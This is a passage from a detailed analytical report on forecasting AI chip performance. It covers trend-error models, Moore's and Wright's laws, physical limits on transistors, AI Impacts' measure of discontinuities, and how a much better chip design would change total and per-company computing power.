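- 32.1 ÷ (1 + 0.63²) = 22.9
- standard deviation = 0.24 × √22.9 = 1.15

An error of 1.15 in the logarithm is a factor of e^1.15, or 3.2. The same calculation for shorter horizons gives:

| Years ahead | Central forecast | Typical error (one standard deviation) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 times cheaper | factor of 1.3 | 1.0 to 2.7 |
| 3 | 4.5 times cheaper | factor of 1.7 | 1.5 to 13 |
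| 5 | 12 times cheaper | factor of 2.1 | 2.8 to 53 |
| 10 | 148 times cheaper | factor of 3.2 | 16 to 1,400 |

At this rate of progress, a factor of 3.2 in the ten-year range equals only 2.3 years of progress. A forecaster can therefore be badly wrong about the cost in a given year and still be roughly right about when transistors will reach a given cost.

AI chips have a shorter record, which widens the forecast range. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies also have larger shocks, whose size, K, is close to 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. If performance per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, K is about 0.23. With 14 years of data, the ten-year forecast is a 16-fold gain with a typical error of a factor of 3.6, so anything from 4- to 57-fold would be unsurprising. For the next three years, the typical error is a factor of 1.7. Foundry roadmaps predict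 transistor density much more accurately than that, but they cover only part of what determines performance per dollar.

### Progress with time or progress with output?

Moore's law, in its general form, makes cost depend on time alone. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed that it depends on experience:

cost = B × (cumulative output)^(−w)

Under Wright's law, the cost per unit falls by a fixed percentage every time the total number of units ever made doubles. The cost per unit is Bx^(−w), where x is the total number of units made, B is a constant and w sets the size of the fall.

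Moore's law implies that progress arrives on schedule however much anyone buys, while Wright's law implies that a spending boom speeds it up and a slump slows it down. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested both laws and four other formulas by using earlier data to predict later known costs for 62 technologies. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula based on annual output, which represents economies of scale without any learning, did worse over short horizons. Another, which combined time and cumulative output, fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison.

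Devendra Sahal had suggested a simple explanation for the near-tie decades earlier. If cumulative output grows as e^(gt) and cost falls as e^(−rt), each doubling of output takes the same time and brings the same percentage fall in cost, so both laws hold, with w = r/g. Output of most of the 62 technologies did grow roughly exponentially, and the values of w that Nagy and colleagues measured cluster around r/g. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found Wright's law only slightly ahead, and when one law's forecast was too high, the other's usually was too.

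Moore's and Wright's laws give different forecasts only when output growth changes, as it has for AI chips. Suppose a chip's cost per operation halves every 2.5 years while cumulative output doubles every year. Then w is 0.4, and each doubling of output cuts the cost by 24%. If cumulative output began to quadruple every year, the cost would halve every 1.25 years under Wright's law, but still every 2.5 years under Moore's.

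Sales of AI computing power grew about sixfold in 2023 and have grown 2.5-fold a year since, according to Epoch AI. Performance per dollar has improved faster since 2023 than over the longer period, as Wright's law predicts. This is weak evidence for the law, because most of the improvement came with a single generation of chips. There is also no obvious unit of output. Measuring output in computing power makes the argument circular, because that total rises partly as a result of better chips, while the boom hardly shows in the number of wafers produced worldwide.

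### A trend line with limits built in

In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu tried to predict where the GPU trend would end. Their model, which they describe in Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, uses 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. They began with 21 features that might predict speed and discarded those that correlated weakly with it, changed irregularly over time or didn't plausibly cause it. Six remained. A statistical test that penalises complicated models favoured just two, the number of cores and the process size, meaning the number of nanometres in the process's name. (A core here is one of the thousands of small arithmetic units in a GPU.) Together they explain 95% of the variation:

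log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.92 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.40 × log₁₀(process size)

Doubling the cores makes a GPU 1.9 times as fast, and halving the process size makes it 1.3 times as fast. The equation works reasonably well for a chip outside the data. It predicts 47 trillion operations a second for the H100, which has 16,896 cores and uses a process from TSMC's 5-nanometre family. The actual figure is 67 trillion.

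Hobbhahn and Besiroglu then extended both trends until each hit a limit. The number of cores had doubled every 2.7 years and process size had halved every 4.8 years. They assumed that transistors can't shrink below about 0.7 nanometres, not much more than the width of a silicon atom, and that shrinking would probably stop between that size and 3 nanometres. After that, designers can still add cores by using fewer transistors in each. The fewest transistors per core in any GPU in the data was 600,000, and the fewest in a GPU used for AI was about 2.4 million, so the minimum is probably around those figures.

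They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different limits and growth rates. In each run, performance growth slows when transistors stop shrinking, typically around 2030, and ends when the number of transistors per core can't fall any further, typically around 2033. They predicted a plateau beginning between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s, or 100 to 1,000 trillion operations a second. This range is for 32-bit arithmetic on ordinary cores, without Tensor Cores.

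#### How the model compares with newer chips

| Chip | Year | 32-bit operations per second, ordinary cores |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 67 trillion |
| AMD MI300X | 2023 | 160 trillion |
| Nvidia GB200, per GPU | 2024 | 90 trillion |
| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra | 2025 | 80 trillion |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 130 trillion |

The Rubin figure is from Nvidia's specifications and the others are from Epoch AI's data. AMD entered the predicted plateau range in 2023, and Nvidia has now entered it too, near the bottom. Nvidia is behind the model's trend, in which the fastest GPUs double in speed every 2.7 years. Starting from the H100, that rate would have led to a speed of about 190 trillion by 2026. Per die, Rubin is no faster than the H100 on this measure.

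The comparison with Blackwell and Rubin reveals little about physical limits, so it doesn't show that the plateau has arrived early. The model measured ordinary 32-bit arithmetic just as designers were making it a low priority. Nvidia chose to use its new transistors for Tensor Cores, which the model leaves out. Epoch AI lists Blackwell Ultra's Tensor Cores at 1,200 trillion operations a second in TF32, a 19-bit format that stands in for 32-bit numbers. That is already above the top of the range, and at 16 bits they reach 2,500 trillion.

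It also left out packages with several dies. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu did consider larger chips, but they used a rule of thumb for ordinary processors to argue that ten times the area would bring only about three times the performance. Under their own equation, however, ten times the cores would make a GPU eight times as fast. They acknowledged other gaps, including stacked chips, the possibility that research costs would slow the shrinking of transistors, and heat, which they included only indirectly.

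The weakest part of the forecast is probably the process size. Judged by its process names, TSMC is close to the trend. Shrinking from N5 in 2020 at the model's rate gives 1.6 nanometres in 2028, the year planned for A14, whose name stands for 14 ångströms, or 1.4 nanometres. If the names were real lengths, going from N2 to A14 would double the transistor density, but TSMC promises an increase of close to 20%. The names could therefore reach 0.7 nanometres on time while the transistors are still far from any atomic limit.

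### The clock speeds that never arrived

The industry's worst published forecast was about clock speed. The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) was a shared plan for chipmakers and their suppliers that listed what each future process would need. *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002) presented the 2001 edition, to which more than 800 people contributed. The last column gives approximate speeds for Intel's fast desktop processors.

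| Year | Clock speed on the 2001 roadmap | Actual speed, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.7 GHz | 2.0 GHz |
| 2004 | 4.0 GHz | 3.8 GHz |
| 2007 | 6.7 GHz | 3.0 GHz |
| 2010 | 11.5 GHz | 3.3 GHz |
| 2013 | 19.3 GHz | 3.5 GHz |
| 2016 | 28.8 GHz | 4.0 GHz |

For three years the forecast was excellent. By 2016 it was seven times too high.

The power needed for switching explains most of the miss:

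switching power = activity × capacitance × voltage² × clock speed

The roadmap projected that voltage would fall from 1.2 volts in 2001 to 0.4 in 2016. That would have cut the energy of each switch to a ninth, offsetting much of the extra power needed for a 17-fold rise in clock speed. But leakage kept the voltage much closer to 1 volt.

Engineers had seen the problem coming. Dennard and his colleagues warned in 1974 that this part of the transistor's behaviour wouldn't scale, and the 2001 roadmap projected that leakage per micrometre of transistor width would rise a thousandfold by 2016. Kahng also warned in his slides that clock speed could no longer double with every process. But many entries on the roadmap were requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet, which the industry called "red bricks". Chipmakers had solved such problems before, and the forecasts depended on them doing so again.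 The roadmap didn't include the limit on a chip's total power as one of its reasons for slower clocks until 2007, when it cut expected growth in clock speed to about 8% a year. By 2011 it had cut that to about 4%.

The same roadmap was far too optimistic about speed but too cautious about manufacturing. It scheduled the 45-nanometre generation for 2010 and the 22-nanometre generation for 2016, but Intel was selling processors made on processes with those names by late 2007 and 2012, respectively. Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* also notes that the industry tended to start new processes sooner than the ITRS expected.

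### What physics allows

Tunnelling limits how far transistors can shrink. An electron has a small chance of appearing on the far side of a barrier it lacks the energy to cross, and that chance rises exponentially as the barrier gets thinner. Thinning a one-electronvolt barrier from 2 nanometres to 1 makes tunnelling about 28,000 times more likely.

How soon physical limits matter depends on the part of the transistor. Epoch AI collected published estimates, which put the minimum at about 1.3 nanometres for the thickness of the oxide insulator under the gate and 3 nanometres for the length of a silicon gate. Researchers have built a fin about 0.6 nanometres wide from a material other than silicon. Gates in current processes are still more than 10 nanometres long, so they can shrink further before reaching the estimated minimum.

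Heat is a tighter constraint today. Rubin gives off around 2,000 watts of heat in a package with about 16 square centimetres of processor silicon. Even if a fifth of that comes from the memory, the processor dies give off about 100 watts per square centimetre, more than ten times as much as the ring of an electric stove. Lowering the voltage would help most, but at room temperature a conventional transistor's gate voltage has to change by at least 60 millivolts for every tenfold cut in current. Cutting the current by a factor of 100,000 between "on" and "off" therefore takes at least 0.3 volts, and real chips need a margin above that.

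The ultimate limit on ordinary computing is much further away. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit must release at least

k × T × ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. Rubin spends 50 to 65 femtojoules on each 4-bit operation in training, or about 20 million times the Landauer bound for a single bit.

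Ordinary transistors can't close most of that gap. One multiplication involves many switching events, each of which needs far more than the minimum energy to be reliable, and the wires between transistors have to be charged too. Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, added up the least energy that switching, wiring and leakage could use. Their central estimate of the limit was 4.7 quadrillion 4-bit operations per joule, about 200 times what processors then achieved. Rubin's specifications put it 240 to 310 times below that limit. Efficiency gains of 40% a year would close the difference in about 17 years, and the 10% to 13% a year that A14 offers would take 45 to 60.

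Estimates for density and speed vary just as widely. Epoch AI cites the pseudonymous analyst Veedrac, who thought transistor density could increase another 20- to 100-fold, depending on how well stacking works. Doubling every two years would produce even a 100-fold increase in about 13 years. A 20-fold increase would take about 50 years at A14's pace of 20% every three years. The 2022 edition of the ITRS's successor projected that a chip's basic dimensions would level off around 2028, so the slowdown may come well before transistors reach atomic limits. Cost and difficulty are already slowing the industry more than tunnelling is.

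### Building upwards

If transistors can't get much smaller, chipmakers can stack them. CFETs, planned for about 2032 on imec's roadmap, would stack the two kinds of transistor in logic circuits, which now sit side by side. Intel, Samsung and TSMC presented experimental versions in December 2023.

Stacking transistors in CFETs could at best halve the area of a basic circuit, and contacts to the lower transistor would use up part of the saving. Density once routinely doubled in two years, but at A14's pace a doubling would take about 11, so CFETs could keep density growing through much of the 2030s even if nothing else shrank. The gain is largely one-time, however, because a second layer saves at most half the area and a third saves only a third of what is left.

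Memory makers already stack more than 200 layers of cells in flash chips, but flash suits stacking unusually well. The makers etch holes through many layers in one step, which keeps the cost down, and almost all the cells are idle at any moment, which keeps the chip cool. The transistors in an AI chip are much more active, and two layers of them would give off twice the heat through the same surface unless each operation used less energy. Each extra layer of transistors also needs many more manufacturing steps. Stacking therefore improves density more than it improves cost or efficiency, which AI developers care about more.

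### When a trend breaks downwards

A forecaster who applied the transistor figures above in 2011 would have expected transistors to be 148 times cheaper by 2021. If the industry estimates that Constantin reproduced are right, the cost hardly fell, and the forecast was off by 5.0 in the natural logarithm, or more than four standard deviations. Under the model, an error that large has a probability of less than one in ten thousand.

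Farmer and Lafond accept that trends sometimes break, but found that breaks across their 53 technologies were too small and too rare to ruin the method. Beyond about 11 years, though, real progress tended to be slower than forecast. Their results are less reassuring for transistors than for technologies in general, because past progress in transistors depended on a kind of shrinking that is running out. A forecaster should therefore extend the lower side of the range further than the formula does.

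Performance on one measure can also fall because designers stop prioritizing it. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 64-bit speed, which scientists need for precise simulations, grew by 41% a year, peaked with the H100 in 2022 and has declined since. Scientists could not have predicted this decline from TSMC's roadmap, because it resulted from Nvidia's decision to give the chip space to AI circuits.

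In the worst plausible case for AI chips, short of a halt in manufacturing, number formats stop shrinking, designers run out of large improvements and power per chip stops rising. Speed per chip would then grow only as fast as new processes save energy, at 10% to 13% a year. After ten years, chips would be about three times as fast, compared with 110 times if the trend since 2015 continued. Progress probably won't slow that much, since designers can still improve memory, packaging and the links between chips. But the changes that have sped up AI chips most since 2016 are closer to running out than improvements in transistors are.

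## What would count as a sudden jump, and has computing had one?

Chip performance can also jump far above its trend. The usual test for such a jump is whether at least ten years of ordinary progress arrived at once. Computing probably had one in the 1940s, when electronic machines overtook electromechanical ones, but no AI chip has clearly produced another. GPUs, Google's first TPU and Nvidia's Tensor Cores each made some neural-network work several times faster, but chips improve so quickly that even a tenfold gain amounts to only about five years of progress.

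### Measuring a jump in years

The test comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop. It calls an abrupt advance a discontinuity and measures how many years early it arrived. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last updated in 2020, counts 10 to 100 years as a moderate discontinuity and more than 100 as a large one. For a measure that grows by a steady percentage,

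years of progress = ln(jump) ÷ ln(annual growth factor)

where the jump is the new value divided by the old one. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* then subtracts the time since the previous record. A measure that stands still for a century and makes up all the lost ground at once hasn't jumped by this standard.

Speed per AI chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year, which gives:

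- a tenfold jump is worth 2.30 ÷ 0.47 = 4.9 years
- a ten-year jump needs a factor of 1.6^10 = 110
- a hundred-year jump needs a factor of 1.6^100, or about 10^20

The required speedup is even larger when we account for the time between launches. A chip launched two years after its predecessor would have to be about 280 times as fast (1.6^12) to count as ten years early.

| Measure | Growth a year | Years of progress in a tenfold gain | Gain needed for a ten-year jump |
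|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per kilogram of explosive, before 1945 | 0.11% | 2,000 | 1.01 times |
| Performance per dollar of AI chips | 32% | 8.3 | 16 times |
| Speed per AI chip | 60% | 4.9 | 110 times |
| Computing power of AI chips sold | 150% | 2.5 | 9,500 times |

The atomic bomb is the most extreme case. The best explosives went from about half the strength of TNT per unit weight in the year 800 to 1.85 times in 1942. The first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500 times the strength of TNT, a 2,400-fold increase that AI Impacts counts as a jump of nearly 7,000 years of progress. The same increase in the speed of AI chips would equal only 17 years of progress. Measures that already grow fast therefore almost never show a large discontinuity, even after a dramatic invention.

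A gain can also fall short of the ten-year test and still greatly surprise forecasters. If performance per dollar rose tenfold in one year, the gain would equal 8.3 years of progress, too few for AI Impacts to count it. Under Farmer and Lafond's error model, though, it would exceed a one-year forecast by more than eight standard deviations. The number of years shows how wrong a forecaster would be about dates, but it is a poor guide to how surprised they should be.

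### What AI Impacts found

AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of abrupt advances through Facebook, Quora, a public bounty and its own searches. For the more promising ones, it looked for historical data, estimated the rate of progress up to each data point and calculated how far ahead of that trend the next point was. A researcher then judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough to make the departure a real surprise. AI Impacts calls the departures that passed this test "robust".

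The group examined 38 trends in about 21 areas. It found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years, which came from 63 events. Only ten of those events caused a robust jump of more than a century, among them the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and a superconductor discovered in 1987.

On average, each trend AI Impacts studied had 0.001 large, robust jumps a year, or about a 1% chance per decade. A forecaster can't apply that rate to chips, because a jump worth a century of progress would multiply chip speed by 10^20. The slower trends in the study could meet the same standard with far smaller gains.

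Two of the areas involved computing, and a third covered how much data communication lines can carry. None of these three had a ten-year jump:

- **Chess programs.** Their playing strength rose smoothly between 1984 and 2018. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* puts one step, in 2007, at a bit over five years of progress.
- **Image recognition.** AlexNet, a neural network trained on two GPUs, won a well-known contest in 2012 and persuaded much of the field to adopt neural networks. Its error rate was less than ten years ahead of trend, but the trend rested on just two years of earlier results.
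- **Telecommunications.** The amount of data that one line could carry, multiplied by distance, grew steadily from 1840 to 2015, through the change from copper to optical fibre.

AI Impacts didn't examine the speed or price of processors, so its investigation gives little direct evidence about chips. It does suggest which measures are likely to jump. The 16 trends for a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each. The six that came closer to a product's overall performance, such as the cotton a worker could clean in a day, averaged 0.3, and none of those discontinuities was large. Six trends are too few to prove much, but the difference has a plausible explanation. A builder can break a size record by accepting a higher cost, but has fewer things to sacrifice when improving a measure closer to what buyers want. If the pattern holds for chips,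 the speed of the single fastest chip should be more prone to sudden jumps than performance per dollar.

### Would another researcher have found the same jumps?

Whether an advance counts as a sudden jump can depend on the measure. The 1858 telegraph cable put the speed of a short message across the Atlantic about 2,000 years ahead of trend, but total communications capacity shows no jump. The atomic bomb was a huge advance in energy per kilogram but not clearly one in energy per dollar. AI Impacts tried to exclude contrived measures, such as the weekly deliveries of seltzer to one researcher's street. It also leaves out the moment when a measure first rises above zero, because that would count as infinitely many years of progress. If a new kind of product matters, it argues, some broader measure that people were already trying to improve should jump too. By that rule, the first chip with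 Tensor Cores has to be compared with other chips on general arithmetic speed. A forecaster can also choose the measure that the forecast needs before looking for jumps in it, as a further safeguard.

AI Impacts went looking for discontinuities, so its finding that 32% of its trends had a large, robust one probably overstates how common they are in technology generally. The group accepts this and treats the figure as something like an upper limit.

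The data are often sparse. For book production, AI Impacts had one figure for every 50 or 100 years, so an ordinary fluctuation could look like a century of progress. The "robust" label is meant to deal with this, and only 20 of the 88 discontinuities received it, but it depends on a researcher's judgement. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of 1858 and one of the ten headline cases, was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship size was growing exponentially. But warships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* notes that the lead shrinks to 11 or 13 years on a curve that allows for this.

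Chip data are much better than this, with new products every year and published specifications. The main uncertainty is the rate of earlier progress. AI Impacts would use only the rate before each advance, but the 60% growth in speed per chip covers the years since 2015, so it already includes the gain from Tensor Cores. Epoch AI's figure without Tensor Cores, 36% a year, is probably closer to the rate before that advance.

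### The best candidates in computing

Computing's clearest jump came before there were any chips. The Harvard Mark I, an electromechanical calculator that started work in 1944, could do about three additions a second. ENIAC, an electronic machine completed in 1945, could do 5,000, or about 1,700 times as many. Even at the rate AI chips improve, a gain that large would take 16 years, and calculating machines had been improving far more slowly.

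The table shows the formula's results for the three best candidates among AI chips, before subtracting elapsed time. Subtracting it changes only the V100's figures much, since that chip came about a year after the P100.

| Advance | Compared with | Gain | Years at 60% growth | Years at 36% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU, training a large network (2009) | two-core processor | up to 70 times | 9.0 | 13.8 |
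| GPU, multiplying matrices (2010) | four-core processor, tuned code | about 4 times | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| First TPU, running networks (2015) | Nvidia K80 GPU | 13–15 times | 5.5–5.8 | 8.4–8.9 |
| V100, peak 16-bit speed (2017) | Nvidia P100 | 5.9 times | 3.8 | 5.8 |
| V100, training an image network (2017) | Nvidia P100 | 2.4 times | 1.9 | 2.8 |

#### From processors to GPUs

Until the late 2000s, most researchers trained neural networks on ordinary processors. In 2009 Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng at Stanford reported that an Nvidia GPU could train a large network up to 70 times as fast as a two-core processor. Work that had taken weeks took about a day. At 36% annual growth, a 70-fold speedup equals almost fourteen years of progress, enough to count as a moderate discontinuity.

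The comparison probably overstates the GPU's advantage. The GPU's peak speed was 933 billion operations a second, 18 times the processor's peak of about 51 billion. For the GPU to be 70 times as fast, the processor must have been running at about a quarter of its peak or less. A year later, engineers at Intel carefully tuned 14 common programs for the same GPU and for a newer four-core processor. The GPU was 2.5 times as fast on average and about four times as fast at multiplying matrices, which is most of what a neural network does. Intel wanted to sell processors, so it had its own reason to prefer a small number. The hardware gain was most likely between 4 and 18 times, equivalent to three to six years of progress at 60% annual growth or five to nine years at 36%.

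Observers could have seen this one coming. GPU makers published the speed of every new model, and video game sales had funded rapid improvement for years. But GPUs were hard to use for anything except graphics until 2007, when Nvidia released CUDA, a set of tools for programming them. Chau's *Diminishing Returns in Machine Learning* calls CUDA crucial for the field. Similarly, aircraft had been getting faster for years before the first non-stop Atlantic flight, but they couldn't affect the record for crossing the ocean until they could fly far enough. They then broke it by a wide margin. A forecaster who extended only the trend for ordinary processors would have missed GPUs, but could have prepared well by also tracking graphics chips. There was plenty of time to react, too, since AlexNet came five years after CUDA.

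#### Google's first TPU

Google began work on its own AI chip in 2013, after estimating that it might need twice as many data centers if people used voice search for three minutes a day. The chip, the first TPU, was running in Google's data centers about fifteen months after the project started. It only ran neural networks that had already been trained, using 8-bit whole numbers, and most of its computing power came from a single grid of 65,536 multipliers.

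In 2017, Norman Jouppi and his colleagues at Google reported that, on a mix of the company's own neural networks, the TPU was 13 to 15 times as fast as one die of Nvidia's K80, a GPU from late 2014. Both chips were made with 28-nanometre processes, which were several years old by then, so practically all of the gain came from design.

The TPU's gain in speed amounts to less than ten years of progress at either growth rate. Counting only the chips and not their host computers, the TPU did 25 to 29 times as much work per watt as the K80. That is almost exactly ten years of progress if energy efficiency grows by 40% a year, and about fourteen at the 26% a year that Epoch AI found in 2023. So the first TPU was arguably a moderate discontinuity on this one measure, for one kind of work.

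Outsiders had no warning of it. Google didn't sell the chip, and revealed it in May 2016 after using it for more than a year. The TPU's speed lead was brief. In September 2016, Nvidia launched the P40, a GPU with its own 8-bit circuits, and said it could run about twice as many queries as the TPU within the same time limit. The TPU remained more power-efficient, since it was rated at 75 watts and the P40 at 250.

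#### Tensor Cores

The V100 of 2017 was the first chip with Tensor Cores. Nvidia rated it at 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second, against 21.2 trillion for the fastest P100. Stefano Markidis and colleagues tested it independently in 2018 and reached 83 trillion. That was about three times the 16-bit speed of the ordinary circuits on the same chip and seven times their 32-bit speed.

Training a whole network involves other steps that Tensor Cores don't speed up, and data has to arrive from memory. In Nvidia's own early test, a standard image-recognition network trained 2.4 times as fast as on the P100. That is one or two years of progress beyond the year between the two chips.

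The public had partial notice. Nvidia put a generation called Volta on its roadmap in 2013, and in 2014 the US government announced two supercomputers that would use it. But Nvidia did not reveal Volta's Tensor Cores until May 2017, a few months before the V100 shipped. Forecasters still had time to adjust after that, because developers had to adapt their software to train with shorter numbers. Epoch AI found that new number formats have taken three to four years to come into wide use.

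### From the best chip to the world's total

A record-breaking chip changes the total amount of computing power only if foundries make a lot of them. Suppose a new design delivers k times as much computing per wafer and takes a share s of the wafers that go into AI chips. The remaining wafers, 1 − s, produce as much as before, so

yearly output = (1 − s) + s × k = 1 + s(k − 1)

times what it would have been. For a design that is ten times better:

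| Share of wafers | Yearly output | Equivalent growth at 2.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9 times | 8 months |
| 25% | 3.25 times | 15 months |
| 50% | 5.5 times | 22 months |
| 100% | 10 times | 30 months |

The growth rate is Epoch AI's estimate of how fast the computing power of new AI chips sold each quarter has grown since 2024. Epoch's older figure of 3.3 times a year also covers 2022 and the surge of 2023. The formula also assumes that memory and packaging keep up.

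#### How fast a new chip can take over

The H100 shows how quickly the share can rise. This table uses Epoch AI's sales estimates for Nvidia's two main generations at the time, including the versions for China with slower links between chips.

| Quarter | A100 and A800 | H100 and H800 | Newer generation's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2022 | 215,000 | 6,000 | 3% |
| Q4 2022 | 141,000 | 32,000 | 19% |
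| Q1 2023 | 88,000 | 64,000 | 42% |
| Q2 2023 | 91,000 | 183,000 | 67% |
| Q3 2023 | 83,000 | 316,000 | 79% |
| Q4 2023 | 24,000 | 442,000 | 95% |

The dies of the two generations are almost the same size, so each generation's share of chips is close to its share of wafers. Epoch AI counts an H100 as 3.2 A100s. With k = 3.2, the formula predicts a 2.9-fold rise in computing power per chip sold as the newer generation's share went from 3% to 95%. The number of chips rose 2.1-fold, and together these increases account for the actual sixfold rise in computing power over fifteen months. An ordinary new generation and a boom in demand thus raised output more than a design ten times as powerful would if it took half the wafers.

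This was close to the best case for speed, because Nvidia already dominated the market and its customers could keep most of their software. A newcomer would first have to win customers and book wafers, so 10% in its first year would be a remarkable success. An established designer with a tenfold advance might reach 50% in little more than a year.

Shipping more chips can also change total computing power suddenly by itself. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the total computing power of the TPUs Broadcom shipped to Google doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. The number of chips rose by about 65%, so the move to faster models multiplied computing power by only 1.2.

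#### The installed base

The total computing power in use changes more slowly still, because older chips keep running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and that this stock had tripled during the year. So about 6.7 million were there at the start and 13.3 million were new. If a tenfold design had taken 10% of the wafers throughout 2025, the total would have been

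6.7 + 13.3 × 1.9 = 32 million

That is 1.6 times the actual figure, or about five months of growth at that year's pace. With half the wafers, the total would have reached 80 million, four times the actual figure, or about fifteen months of growth.

Uncertainty about how much computing power is in use today is nearly as large as the smaller of these effects, because chips aren't put to use the day they are sold. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. A forecaster who confuses chips sold with chips in use could therefore be off by a factor of 1.25 to 1.7 without any new invention.

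The total also depends on what is counted. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. The first figure comes from an index that includes memory and the links between chips. A design that improved only those would hardly change a forecast in FLOP/s, but it could greatly increase the number of agents companies can run.

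### What this means for AI forecasts

Forecasts based on total computing power are fairly safe from a surprise advance in the best chip. If a chip design ten times better took a modest share of wafers, total computing power would reach a given level several months early, a small error compared with the others in a forecast five or ten years ahead. The forecaster would also have some warning, because the new chip's share would take several quarters to grow.

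A sudden hardware advance could upset forecasts of the largest AI models more than forecasts of the world's total computing power, because one company might get most of the new chips. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, or 10 to 15% of the computing power in operation. In the example with 10% of wafers, the new design would have supplied 13.3 million H100-equivalents. If OpenAI had received all of them, its computing power would have been almost nine times as large. OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year, so the new chips would have put the company roughly nineteen months ahead of its trend, compared with five months for the world as a whole. The example is extreme, but Google kept the whole first generation of TPUs for itself.

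Total chip output will probably become a better guide to the leading companies' computing power as their share of it rises. In one of Epoch AI's illustrations, two companies start with 20% of the world's AI computing power, and their share grows by a third each year, reaching about 80% within five years. After that they could hardly grow faster than the total, and a forecaster who knew how many chips the industry would make could set a fairly tight limit on the largest training runs.

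A lasting change in the growth rate would be harder to handle than a single jump. If a new design raised output once, forecasts would stay wrong by the same number of months, but if it also led to faster improvement, the error would grow every year. For example, if AI computing output were forecast to grow 2.5 times a year and instead grew 3.5 times a year, it would be 5.4 times the forecast after five years. Making half the world's wafers with a design ten times as productive would have about the same effect. After the first year, output would be only 40% above the forecast, which a forecaster could easily mistake for a good year. In AI Impacts' data, 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change of pace at some point, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a discontinuity.

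## Could a new chip design made in existing plants produce a jump?

A new design is the most likely cause of a jump that surprises outsiders, because its maker needn't wait for a new process or a new plant. Several unusual designs already generate text for a single user a few times faster than Nvidia's GPUs, and one demonstration chip is dozens of times faster on a small model. But none has clearly multiplied the work that a wafer of chips can do for many users at once, which matters more for the world's total AI capacity.

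### How much warning a new design gives

A chip made on an existing process can be finished about six months after tape-out if the first version works. Design adds to that time, but Google's entire first TPU project took only about fifteen months. Until launch, only the designer, its suppliers and the foundry need to know what the chip does.

Start-ups usually give more warning than large companies because they must attract investors. Taalas, a Toronto company that builds single AI models into silicon, started in 2023 and had raised about $219 million by February 2026, according to CBINEWS's *AMD收购Taalas* (2026), a Chinese trade report. But so many companies announce new designs that outsiders can't easily tell which ones will matter. *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2025) lists more than 120 AI chips and systems from about fifty companies.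 Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* counts only four kinds of design with real deployment: GPUs, chips built around a grid of multipliers (such as Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium), Cerebras's wafer-sized chip, and Groq's language processor.

### Why processors wait for memory

Most of the new designs are meant to solve the same problem, which is that a GPU generating text for one person spends nearly all its time waiting for data.

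The roofline model, a standard way to estimate how fast a program can run on a given chip, explains why. A program can run short of either arithmetic or data, so

speed = the lower of peak arithmetic and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Operations per byte is the number of calculations the program does for each byte it fetches from memory. On a graph, the limit slopes upward and then goes flat, like the edge of a roof.

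Take Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta with 8 billion weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. At 16 bits each weight takes two bytes, so the model fills 16 gigabytes. It writes one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For each token, the chip has to fetch every weight, multiply by it and add the result to a running total. That makes 16 billion operations on 16 billion bytes, or one operation per byte. An H100 has two limits:

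- arithmetic: 990 trillion ÷ 16 billion = 62,000 tokens a second
- memory: 3.35 trillion bytes ÷ 16 billion bytes = 209 tokens a second

The lower limit applies, so the arithmetic circuits are busy about 0.3% of the time.

Operators get around this by serving many users at once, which is called batching. The chip fetches each weight once and uses it for everyone. With 100 users it does 100 operations per byte, so total output rises a hundredfold while each user still gets about 200 tokens a second. On an H100, arithmetic becomes the limit at about 300 operations per byte (990 ÷ 3.35). In practice, the gains stop sooner because the chip also has to fetch a separate record of each user's conversation.

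Nvidia's H200 is a useful test of this account because it has the same die as the H100 but more memory and 1.4 times the bandwidth. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an investor's analysis, reports that the H200 produces up to 1.9 times as many tokens as the H100 on a model with 70 billion weights. The gain probably exceeds the increase in bandwidth because the larger memory also has room for more users.

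Batching doesn't give any one user a faster answer. For that, the weights have to reach the arithmetic circuits faster.

### Keeping the weights on the die

One solution is to store the weights on the processor die, in memory called SRAM. It is extremely fast because it sits beside the arithmetic circuits. But each bit of SRAM normally takes six transistors, while each bit of HBM takes one transistor and a capacitor, so SRAM holds far less in the same area.

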